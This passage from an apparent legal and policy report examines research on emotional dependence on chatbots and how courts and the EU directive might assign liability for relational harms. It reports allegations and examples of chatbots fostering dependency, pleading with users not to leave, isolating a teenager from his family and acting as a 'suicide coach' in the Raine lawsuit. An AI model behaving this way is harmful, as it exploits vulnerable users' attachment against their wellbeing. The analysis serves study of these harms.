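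*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

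Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether people would keep wanting the chatbot even as they enjoyed it less, as happens in addiction. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the whole month, however, people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference grew slightly from week to week.

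The study also included a test that didn't rely on self-report. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one.

23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person will show this pattern. When the conversations are also about emotional matters, the figure is one in 11. The pattern is not a diagnosis, and nobody yet knows how many of these people would later have trouble stopping.

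The same trial found neither harm nor benefit to health from relationship-seeking. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects consistent with the data) from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. The estimate for social health, which covers loneliness and social connection, was 0.04, also indistinguishable from zero. People who discussed their feelings with the chatbot ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. People became attached within the month, but that was apparently too short a time for attachment to change how they were doing. The comparison is also between two kinds of chatbot, so it provides little evidence about whether either is better than none.

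The trial by OpenAI and MIT has a similar gap. The researchers asked its 981 participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, by text or voice and on different kinds of topic. Both loneliness and time with other people fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group that used no chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't rule out holidays or the season as the cause. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and with less human contact. But participants chose how much extra time to spend, so lonelier people may simply have talked for longer. Average dependence after the first week was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, so most participants reported little dependence, and the average reveals little about the few who were highly dependent.

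### Taking the chatbot away

Researchers have begun to study what happens when people stop using chatbots, since fewer people remain who have never used one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 American ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks or, in the comparison group, one day. A browser extension blocked the services and checked for violations. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the trial ended. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

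About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that, without AI, they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. If that explains the result, a chatbot can displace human contact without the user forming a relationship with it, and a law covering only companion chatbots would not address this kind of isolation.

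The result is suggestive but not strong. If abstaining did nothing, an effect this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. About 26% of the comparison group dropped out, compared with 14% of the abstainers. The participants also knew that they were abstaining, which may have affected their answers. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI much less than the comparison group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. If people can misjudge their usage by that much, they may also misjudge how lonely they have been.

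### What happens over a year

The longest studies follow people for about 12 months but don't randomly assign them. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again a year later. People who used chatbots intensively tended to keep doing so, and those who used them more for social purposes at follow-up had lower well-being, even after adjustment for their initial well-being. Chatbot use appeared to lower well-being by reducing human contact. Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, but the resulting loss of well-being was only about 0.02.

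However, the researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use came before or after the loss of contact. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had also dropped out by then, mostly because they had left the website where they were recruited, and people with lower well-being were more likely to take the second survey.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found different results depending on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more isolated. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not lead to a significant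 loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

The second pattern is the selection problem, in which lonely people seek out chatbots, which makes chatbots look like a cause of loneliness. In their 2025 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship. These users reported lower well-being, but part of that gap must have existed before they started using the app.

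Comparisons over time can also mislead because people were already talking to each other less before modern chatbots existed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an analysis of audio recordings of over 2,000 people, which found that the average number of words people spoke in a day fell by about 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, a total drop of 28%. Attributing all the change in social life between 2019 and 2026 to chatbots would include some of that older decline.

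Most of these findings fit together if chatbots give quick relief that doesn't build up over time. The psychologist Elizabeth Dunn, a co-author of the year-long study and the texting trial, compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving but no substitute for better food. She also says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people. This gap is serious because lonelier people gained the most in the short experiments and may lose the most if chatbots replace human contact.

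### Dependence without visible harm

People can depend on a chatbot without being harmed by it. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of people who use companion chatbots, found the highest levels of problematic use in two groups, "Lonely Moderate Users" and "Fulfilled Dependent Users." People in the second group score high on a scale of compulsive use but aren't especially unhappy. Whether they have suffered a loss that the law should recognise is partly a question of values that a scale can't settle.

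*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a classification that separates reliance, overreliance and relational harm. Reliance means turning to an AI for emotional support, which may be harmless. It becomes overreliance when it is compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's own judgment. Relational harm is a separate category for bad consequences. It covers roughly what the term covers in this report, except that dependence alone doesn't count.

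Nguyen and colleagues applied the scheme to 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure role-play. They found at least one behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2% of the histories and visible harm in 10.5%, or about a dozen. The overreliance behaviours appeared in fewer than one in ten of the users' messages. The donors volunteered, so the percentages don't describe users in general.

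The 10.5% could also be too low, because a transcript shows harm only if the user mentions it. Eom and colleagues point out that people easily treat gradual or ambiguous harms as personal problems. A user who blames only themselves for losing touch with friends may never mention it to the chatbot.

The companies' own figures are far lower. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were about emotional needs, and that fewer than 0.5% involved companionship or role-play.

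These rates don't contradict the 63.2%, because they measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues counted any sign of overreliance in a user's whole history on a companion service. OpenAI looked for stronger signs within one week among all ChatGPT users, including those who use it for homework, code or recipes. A share of messages or conversations can also make a problem look rarer than it is, since a dependent user's messages are a tiny part of the total. OpenAI defined heightened attachment itself and holds the conversations, so outsiders can't recalculate the figure with a different threshold.

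### A small effect on many people

A court that finds a company liable has to award a sum to a particular person, while a legislature that imposes a design mandate needs only good evidence about users as a group. That difference matters most when the average effect on users is small.

Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations when participants in Zhao and colleagues' study stopped using chatbots. Suppose that chatbot use raises loneliness by the same amount. If scores follow a bell curve and we call the loneliest 10% of people severely lonely, the increase would raise that share from 10% to 11.9%, or about 19,000 more people per million users.

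None of the 19,000 could easily prove it. With a shift of 0.10 standard deviations, a randomly chosen user would be lonelier than a randomly chosen non-user only about 53% of the time. Ordinary events such as a house move or a new job can change a person's loneliness by far more than that. A simple trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of that size. A regulator or a company could run such a trial, but a plaintiff has data on only one person.

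A mandate can also rely on a proxy, something easier to measure that tends to accompany the harm. Hours of use are the obvious candidate because companies already record them, but the evidence is mixed. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, longer daily use was associated with worse scores on all four scales. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from giving up AI, but people who used it for longer each day did not. The 2025 survey of Character.AI users found higher well-being among heavier users overall, and lower well-being only with companionship use. A cap on hours would therefore restrict many contented users and miss some who are in trouble.

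Regulators could also test the product instead of its users. *CoMPASS* (2026) is a benchmark that measures how chatbots respond to simulated users who have cut themselves off from people and depend almost entirely on the chatbot. *CoMPASS* argues that a chatbot shouldn't encourage such a user, whether or not companion chatbots do good overall. A regulator could run a test like this without measuring anyone's loneliness, but it would still have to show that chatbots with bad scores leave real users worse off.

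A regulator can set a mandate without being sure which people suffer harm, but it needs to know how large the harm is, not only that it exists. In the economic model, the regulator sets the standard according to the average harm, so an overestimate leads to a rule that costs more than it saves.

### Putting a price on lost company

*Tort Damages* (Arlen, 1998), a survey of the economics of compensation, defines a good as replaceable if its owner believes that equivalents are available on the market. If someone wrecks your car, damages equal to its market price fully compensate you and, under strict liability, give the other driver the right incentive to be careful. A friendship isn't replaceable in this sense, so the amount that would comfort the victim may differ from the amount that would deter the company.

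American courts deal with such losses through non-economic damages, which cover pain, distress and lost enjoyment of life. Judges generally tell juries to award a reasonable amount, without giving them a formula, and many states cap these awards in at least some kinds of cases. When an accident badly injures a married person, most states already let the spouse sue for "loss of consortium," which includes the loss of the injured person's company. The jury in such a case can compare the marriage before and after an obvious injury, but there is no such dividing line when a user's friendships fade over two years.

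Economists often value a loss by what people would pay to reduce the risk of it. If a user would pay $50 to avoid the one-in-23 chance of dependency that Kirk and colleagues estimated, that user is in effect treating dependency as a loss of $1,150 (23 × $50). The $50 is invented, and a real figure would have to come from surveys or from people's choices.

Governments also put money values on well-being. British Treasury guidance values a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a 0-to-10 scale, at about £13,000 per year in 2019 prices. At that rate, a chatbot that lowered its users' life satisfaction by a hundredth of a point for a year would do £130 of harm per user, or £130 million across a million users.

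The trials don't show that chatbots lower life satisfaction, but even the large trial by Kirk and colleagues could not rule out a loss of 0.05 standard deviations in emotional health. If life satisfaction fell by the same amount, the loss would be very roughly a tenth of a point, or £1,300 per person per year at the Treasury's rate. Across millions of people, a harm that the trial could not exclude would be very costly.

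Courts may not need to put an exact monetary value on the harm. Under negligence, a company's expected liability jumps as soon as its care falls below the required standard, so, as Arlen explains, an award well below the true loss can still make care worthwhile. The argument weakens if victims can recover only for the extra harm that the missing care would have prevented, because the jump then disappears. It also doesn't help a user who can't show a loss.

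The opposite worry is that awards to vulnerable users might be too large. Under the "thin skull" rule, a company that harms an unusually sensitive person pays for the full harm, even if most people would have been barely affected. Arlen considers the rule efficient because it makes injurers account for all the harm they can expect to cause. Unusually sensitive users may be a large part of the market for a company that sells companionship to lonely people.

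### Setting benefits against harm

A user who lost touch with friends may also have had two years of comfort from the chatbot, and American courts can take that comfort into account when setting damages. Under the usual rule, a benefit reduces damages only if it served the same interest that was harmed, and only as far as is fair. A surgeon who ruins a patient's hand can't deduct the pleasure the patient took in the hospital garden. But a chatbot company could argue that its product gave the user companionship, which is the same interest the user lost.

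That argument is hard to judge because relief appears within minutes and loss, if any, over months, and researchers often measure the two on different scales. Comparing them requires a judgment about how much relief would make up for a lost friend. Users' own assessments may not help, because someone who feels better after each conversation, as most companion users in Elon University's research say they do, may not notice the slower change.

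Benefits also vary from person to person. When Zhao and colleagues asked participants who had gone two weeks without AI about their social lives, 41.5% of the answers described improvement, 42.3% described little or no change, and 8.8% described worse or mixed results. Some uses of chatbots can increase human contact. In an experiment by Dunn and colleagues, people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with AI were more likely to later have it with the real person.

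Zhao and colleagues probably underestimate these benefits, because they recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week. This excluded anyone who valued it more, perhaps including those who relied on it most.

In a lawsuit, the court weighs benefits and harms to the plaintiff alone. Suppose a companion is worth $100 a year to each of 900 users and does $500 of harm to each of another 100. The total benefit is $90,000 and the total harm is $50,000, so users are better off overall. If all 100 harmed users sued successfully, the company would pay $50,000, and its only gain from the other 900 would be their subscription fees. If those fees came to less than $50,000, the company might withdraw a product that does more good than harm.

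This problem is smaller when we judge a design instead of the whole product, because only the benefits users would lose under the safer design count. This is the second of Knox and colleagues' two comparisons. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found the relationship-avoiding versions less likeable, and their mood after a conversation was about 2.5 points lower on a 100-point scale. But they found those versions just as helpful, and their emotional and social health was no worse after a month. On that evidence, users would mostly lose momentary pleasure if a chatbot were made less relationship-seeking. However, the participants were a cross-section of British adults, and the average could hide a real loss for housebound people who have few others to talk to.

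## Can one person's harm be traced to a chatbot?

A court can make a company pay only for harm that the company caused. In cases about drugs and chemicals, American courts split this requirement into general causation (whether the product can cause that kind of harm) and specific causation (whether it caused the plaintiff's harm). Experiments that compare large groups can settle general causation, but they can't settle specific causation because nobody can observe how the plaintiff would have fared without the chatbot.

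### What a plaintiff has to prove

The usual test of specific causation is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. This test fails when two causes would each have been enough. If two arsonists set fires that merge and destroy a house, and either fire would have burned it down alone, neither fire is a but-for cause, so neither arsonist would be liable under the test.

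California courts ask instead whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* traces this test to a 1991 decision, *Mitchell v. Gonzales*. Under the state's standard jury instruction, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial but needn't be the only cause. Conduct that made no difference to the outcome usually doesn't count, so the two tests mostly give the same result. But the California wording may help plaintiffs whose harm has many causes, because it focuses jurors on what contributed to the harm.

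The harm must also be closely enough related to the wrong, a requirement lawyers call proximate cause. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) describes an 1899 case in which a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. The streetcar would have been elsewhere if it had kept to the limit, so speeding was a but-for cause. But speeding didn't make it any more likely that a tree would hit the streetcar, and the court refused to blame the accident on speeding. Relational harms often present the opposite problem, in that a chatbot may make isolation more likely across a million users although no single user can show that they would not have become isolated without it.

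Under negligence, a company is responsible only for the harm that its carelessness added. Ben-Shahar gives the example of a stadium that needs a 10-foot fence but has a 9-foot one. The owner should pay only for injuries from balls that a 10-foot fence would have stopped. Similarly, a chatbot that pleads with users not to log off should be compared with the same chatbot without the pleas. Suppose 1,000 people in a group would be severely lonely with no chatbot, 1,200 with the chatbot without pleas, and 1,250 with the pleading one. The pleas would account for only 50 of the 1,250 cases, or 4%.

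Courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening cause, a deliberate act that broke the causal link between the defendant's wrong and the death, so the family could not recover damages. They made exceptions when the wrong had caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse, and when the defendant, such as a jail or psychiatric hospital, had a duty to protect someone in its care. Many courts now also ask whether the suicide was foreseeable.

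A family suing a chatbot company can argue that months of conversation worsened the user's illness, or that the user's own messages made the danger clear. It is unsettled whether a company that sells companionship owes its users anything like a hospital's duty. Ayanian expects the outcome of the negligence and wrongful-death claims already filed against OpenAI to depend on causation and heavily on the facts of each case.

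### When the evidence is statistical

Some plaintiffs have little evidence beyond a difference between groups. Relative risk, R, measures that difference by dividing the rate of a harm among users by the rate among similar people who don't use the product. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 of every 100,000 non-users and 1,250 of every 100,000 users become depressed in a year. R is then 1.25, and the product caused 250 of the 1,250 cases among users. If we know nothing else about a depressed user, the chance that the product caused the depression is 250/1,250, or 20%. In general, it is (R − 1)/R.

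A plaintiff in a civil case normally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, a probability above 50%. The formula gives more than 50% only when R is above 2. When R is 1.25, none of the 1,250 depressed users can recover damages, although the company harmed 250 of them. If R is 2.5, all 2,500 depressed users can recover damages, including 1,000 who would have become depressed anyway. The table assumes a loss of $10,000 per case.

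| | R = 1.25 | R = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among 100,000 users | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| Cases the product caused | 250 | 1,500 |
| Chance that it caused any one case | 20% | 60% |
| Harm the company caused | $2.5 million | $15 million |
| Payment under the more-likely-than-not rule | $0 | $25 million |
| Payment under proportional liability | $2.5 million | $15 million |

American courts have disagreed about how strictly to apply this arithmetic. In 1995 a federal appeals court held that families who relied on statistics to blame the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects had to show that it more than doubled the risk. Other courts treat R as one piece of evidence among several.

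The effects measured in chatbot trials so far fall well short of a doubling. The shift in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations discussed earlier would raise the share of severely lonely people from 10% to 11.9%, which gives an R of about 1.19 and a probability of 16%. The average effect would have to be about 0.44 standard deviations for R to reach 2.

Ben-Shahar calls the result "recurring misses," a term from the law professors Saul Levmore and Daniel Farber. If a company's product always has an R of 1.25, its probability of liability in Shavell's model, q, is zero no matter how many users sue on statistical evidence. The rule also gives a company with an R of 2.5 an incentive to make its product just safe enough to bring R below 2, which would cut its liability from $25 million to nothing while the product still caused almost 1,000 cases of depression.

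The formula can understate the harm in two ways. First, if the chatbot brings forward a breakdown that would have happened later in the period, the final count includes no extra case, even though the user has lost good years. Second, cases the chatbot prevents can offset cases it causes. Suppose the chatbot in the example prevented 200 of the original 1,000 depressions and caused 450 new ones. The total is still 1,250, but the chatbot caused 36% of the cases, rather than the 20% the formula gives. This could easily happen with a chatbot that comforts some people and isolates others.

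The formula can also overstate the harm, because the selection problem described earlier can push R above 1 even if the chatbots do nothing.

### Paying in proportion to the probability

Under proportional liability, a court awards each plaintiff the harm multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused it. If R is 1.25, each of the 1,250 depressed users receives $2,000, for a total of $2.5 million. If R is 2.5, each of the 2,500 receives $6,000, for a total of $15 million. Both totals equal the harm the company caused, which gives it the right incentive to take care, as Shavell showed in work that Ben-Shahar summarises.

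California's Supreme Court used a related approach in 1980 in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*. The plaintiff's mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy, and the plaintiff could not identify its manufacturer. The court let such plaintiffs recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. A chatbot user, by contrast, knows who provided the chatbot but is unsure whether it or something else in life caused the harm. American courts have generally been less willing to divide damages when the cause of the harm is uncertain.

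One objection is that proportional awards are wrong in almost every individual case. The legal scholar David Kaye argued that the 50% rule minimises the total of courts' mistakes, if paying too much is as bad as paying too little. In the example with R at 1.25, the 50% rule leaves 250 victims short by $10,000 each, a total error of $2.5 million. Proportional liability leaves the same 250 short by $8,000 each and gives the other 1,000 people $2,000 each that the company didn't owe them, a total error of $4 million. But accurate verdicts don't protect future users if the company never has to pay, so the choice depends on whether a court's job is to be right about the person in front of it or to make companies take the right amount of care.

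Levmore makes a different objection, that plaintiffs who can collect something without firm proof will put less effort into finding it. This is less of a worry with chatbots because the companies hold most of the evidence, and a company that pays a share of the damages in every case has a strong reason to show which cases it didn't cause.

Cost is the more serious problem. Proportional liability allows more lawsuits, and in each one the court has to estimate the probability that the chatbot caused the harm, instead of deciding only whether it passes 50%. The awards are also smaller. If that probability were 20% for a $10,000 loss, the user would be suing for $2,000, which wouldn't pay for an expert witness. Without class actions or a fixed schedule of payments, users wouldn't file such small claims, so proportional liability wouldn't help the people whose claims now fail in court.

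The estimate of R also has to be accurate. If selection made a harmless product appear to have an R of 1.10, its provider would pay for 9% of all its users' depression, whereas under the ordinary rule it would pay nothing.

The legal scholars Ariel Porat and Alex Stein proposed that when the cause of a harm is uncertain, the party that could best have prevented the uncertainty should pay for it. A chatbot provider could often have run a trial comparing its design with a safer one. If it ran no trial, it would pay for the uncertainty. If it ran one, the court could decide the case in the ordinary way. Others would let people recover damages for the risk itself, before any harm appears. This would avoid the wait for slow harms but allow even more claims. Ben-Shahar lists safety regulation as another answer.

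### What the records can and can't show

Plaintiffs suing over chatbots will often have better records than people suing over other slow harms. A smoker can't list every cigarette, but a chatbot provider may hold every message with its timestamp. The logs can show whether a user spent more time with the chatbot while mentioning friends less, whether the chatbot encouraged the change, and how it responded to talk of self-harm. The complaints that Ayanian describes rely on such messages. Logs can also help the company, because users tell chatbots about divorces, bullying and past depression, and a chatbot may have urged them many times to call a friend.

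Companies may also have compared versions of their chatbots on large random groups of users, and a court could order them to hand over the results. If a version with more emotional language left users more distressed, the experiment would be strong evidence of general causation and might provide a value for R. But it would help only if the company had measured distress and not just time spent in the app. The logs would contain what users wrote before and after a sudden product change, such as the removal of a companion's personality.

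Prior illness makes specific causation harder to prove. In the example with R at 1.25, suppose that 800 of the 1,000 cases that would have happened anyway are among people with a history of depression, and that the chatbot's 250 extra cases are split evenly between people with and without that history. The chance that the chatbot caused a given case is then about 38% for someone with no history (125 of 325) and about 14% for someone with one (125 of 925). A plaintiff with a history can still recover damages, but only for the worsening of the illness, which someone has to separate from what would have happened anyway.

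Family circumstances and a chatbot often combine to cause harm. Ben-Shahar gives the example of an illness that affects 1% of people who use a product, 4% of those who smoke, and 15% of those who do both. If we replace smoking with an unhappy home and the product with a chatbot, the chatbot's share of the blame could reasonably be anything from 7% (its effect alone, 1 of 15) to 73% (what it adds to the unhappy home, 11 of 15). One published method splits the extra risk from the combination equally, which gives 40%. Critics replied that courts can't choose among these answers by logic alone and should pick the one that gives the best incentives.

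Many users also have several apps. A teenager may talk to two companion chatbots and spend hours on social media. Each company will blame the others, and its own logs cover only part of the teenager's day.

Delay also causes a legal problem. In California, an adult generally has two years to sue for a personal injury. The period can start later if the person had no reason to suspect that someone's wrongdoing had caused the injury. For children it usually starts at 18, which gives teenagers a good deal of time. An adult who felt uneasy about a chatbot in 2026 but didn't connect the chatbot to lost friendships until 2029 would have to argue about when a reasonable person would have made the connection.

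### What juries decided about social media

Trials over social media are the closest guide to how jurors handle such evidence. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the case of a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. She said that using Instagram and YouTube as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health struggles (Fortune, 2026).

The jurors answered the same seven yes-or-no questions about each company, which appear in the Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). The questions about Meta were, in substance:

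1. Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was or was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users wouldn't realise the danger?
5. Did it fail to warn of the danger adequately?
6. Would a reasonable company have given a warning or instructions?
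7. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The jury answered yes to all seven questions for both companies. The second question was about Meta's negligence, not Instagram as a whole, so in principle the jurors had to separate the effect of the careless design from the effect of the app, as in the fence example. But the forms did not require them to estimate a probability or say how much of the harm had other causes.

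Meta argued that K.G.M. had a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* explains that this wasn't enough because her lawyers had to prove only that social media was a substantial factor in her struggles, not that it had caused them.

The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. They split 10 to 2, according to the plaintiff's lawyers, MLex reports. California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case. They awarded $3 million in compensation, $2.1 million from Meta and $0.9 million from YouTube, and the same amounts in punitive damages. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July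 and YouTube followed a few days later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

The verdict helps people suing over chatbots because it shows that jurors may find causation despite a plaintiff's difficult childhood and therapists who blamed other things. But it came from one divided jury and is under appeal, so I wouldn't read too much into it. K.G.M. also complained of depression and anxiety, conditions that doctors diagnose and jurors recognise. An adult whose complaint is seeing friends less often would have a harder case, even with the same evidence about design.

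New Mexico sued Meta under consumer protection law, so it didn't have to trace a particular child's depression to Instagram. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). In a separate federal case, Meta settled with 29 states during the trial in August.

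### Europe's new product liability law

The EU has changed the rules of proof. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires all 27 member states to make manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, even if they were not careless. It applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026.

Software counts as a product under the directive, including AI systems used over the internet, and its developer is the manufacturer. The directive covers free services if a company supplies them commercially. Information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product, so a provider might argue that a chatbot's replies are information too. That argument looks weak to me because, according to the directive's preamble, software can cause damage through its execution, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop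 unexpected behaviour remains liable. No court has yet ruled on the question.

In Europe, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A warning can't make an unsafe product safe. The existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect, so the American argument that a reasonable alternative design was available is less decisive in Europe.

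The directive covers psychological harm only if it is "medically recognised." Under the preamble, the harm must affect the person's general health and be serious enough that it could require therapy or treatment. A depressive illness could qualify, but the twelve thousand lost evenings in the earlier example would not, no matter how strong the evidence that a chatbot caused them. National law determines whether a victim with a recognised illness can also get compensation for pain and suffering.

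The directive makes evidence easier for claimants to get. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the company may have to compile it into a new document. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Courts must protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what is necessary. Companies can request evidence too, which could include a user's medical records or conversations with other chatbots.

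Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume the link in two situations. One is when the claimant has proved the defect and the harm is of a kind that such defects typically cause, judged mainly by similar cases. The other is when technical or scientific complexity makes the link excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the link is likely. The preamble gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity. Companies can rebut either presumption.

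These presumptions would help a user who has a strong case but can't explain how the model works. They would help much less when a chatbot has a small effect on many people, because a 20% chance that it caused one user's depression doesn't make the link likely. Depression also has too many common causes for courts to assume that it typically follows from one chatbot feature. In a 2017 vaccine case, the EU's highest court had already allowed national courts to infer causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus, as Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes.

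A company can't reduce what it owes because a third party also contributed to the damage, but a court may reduce the award if the user was at fault. Users have three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. They lose the right to compensation 10 years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may matter a lot while research on chatbots is so new. Member states may restrict that defence.

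Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and it takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

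National laws may also differ on points that matter for chatbots. The Dutch draft doesn't mention the requirement that psychological harm be medically recognized, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026). If Dutch courts took the omission literally, they might compensate some distress that a German court would not. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose presuming causation at a lower threshold than "excessive" difficulty of proof, which may conflict with the directive.

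A directive binds governments, and people generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant would have to sue the state for being late or rely on the old law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

The new law won't cover every chatbot at once, even where it is in force. The old rules still apply to products that were on the market before 9 December 2026, unless a later change is substantial enough to make them new products. An update can be such a change if it increases the risk and alters the product's purpose or performance in ways the company hadn't foreseen. For a companion chatbot launched in 2024 and updated every few months, the parties may first have to argue about which version harmed the user.

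## Which harms reach a court, and what have courts decided?

The probability of liability, q, depends on who sues and who wins. By December 2026, families and users had filed dozens of lawsuits over chatbots, nearly all after a death, an act of violence or a psychotic episode. Judges have ruled on which claims may go ahead, but there is no reported verdict on whether a chatbot hurt anyone.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

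The earliest ruling came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida. She sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. According to a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, Garcia alleges that Setzer became addicted to the app, that his mental health declined, and that he died less than a year after he began using it.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a valid claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, including the claims for wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

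Conway treated the app as a product, but only where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). The limit goes back to older cases about books. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher strictly liable to two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after relying on its encyclopedia, because the ideas in a book aren't a product. By the same reasoning, a missing age check is part of the product, though a character's opinion about death may not be.

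Character.AI also argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output is protected speech, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains. The company could still make the argument again with evidence. In July 2025 the court refused to let it appeal immediately.

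Google had employed both founders, and in 2024 it rehired them and licensed Character.AI's technology. Tech Justice Law, a nonprofit that represented Garcia, reports that the judge kept Google in the case because Garcia had sufficiently alleged that it significantly helped launch and operate the chatbot and knew of the harms. The founders stayed in the case too, because of their personal involvement in the product.

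In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in other states. A settlement counts towards q because the company still pays. But it meant that no jury weighed the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's rulings, which don't bind other judges. Because the terms are undisclosed, other companies can't easily learn what a case like this costs.

### The cases against OpenAI

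The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, brought the first suit of this kind against OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT became their son's suicide coach. They also allege a relational harm, that the chatbot systematically isolated him from the people he loved, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI answered that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. It said Raine had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

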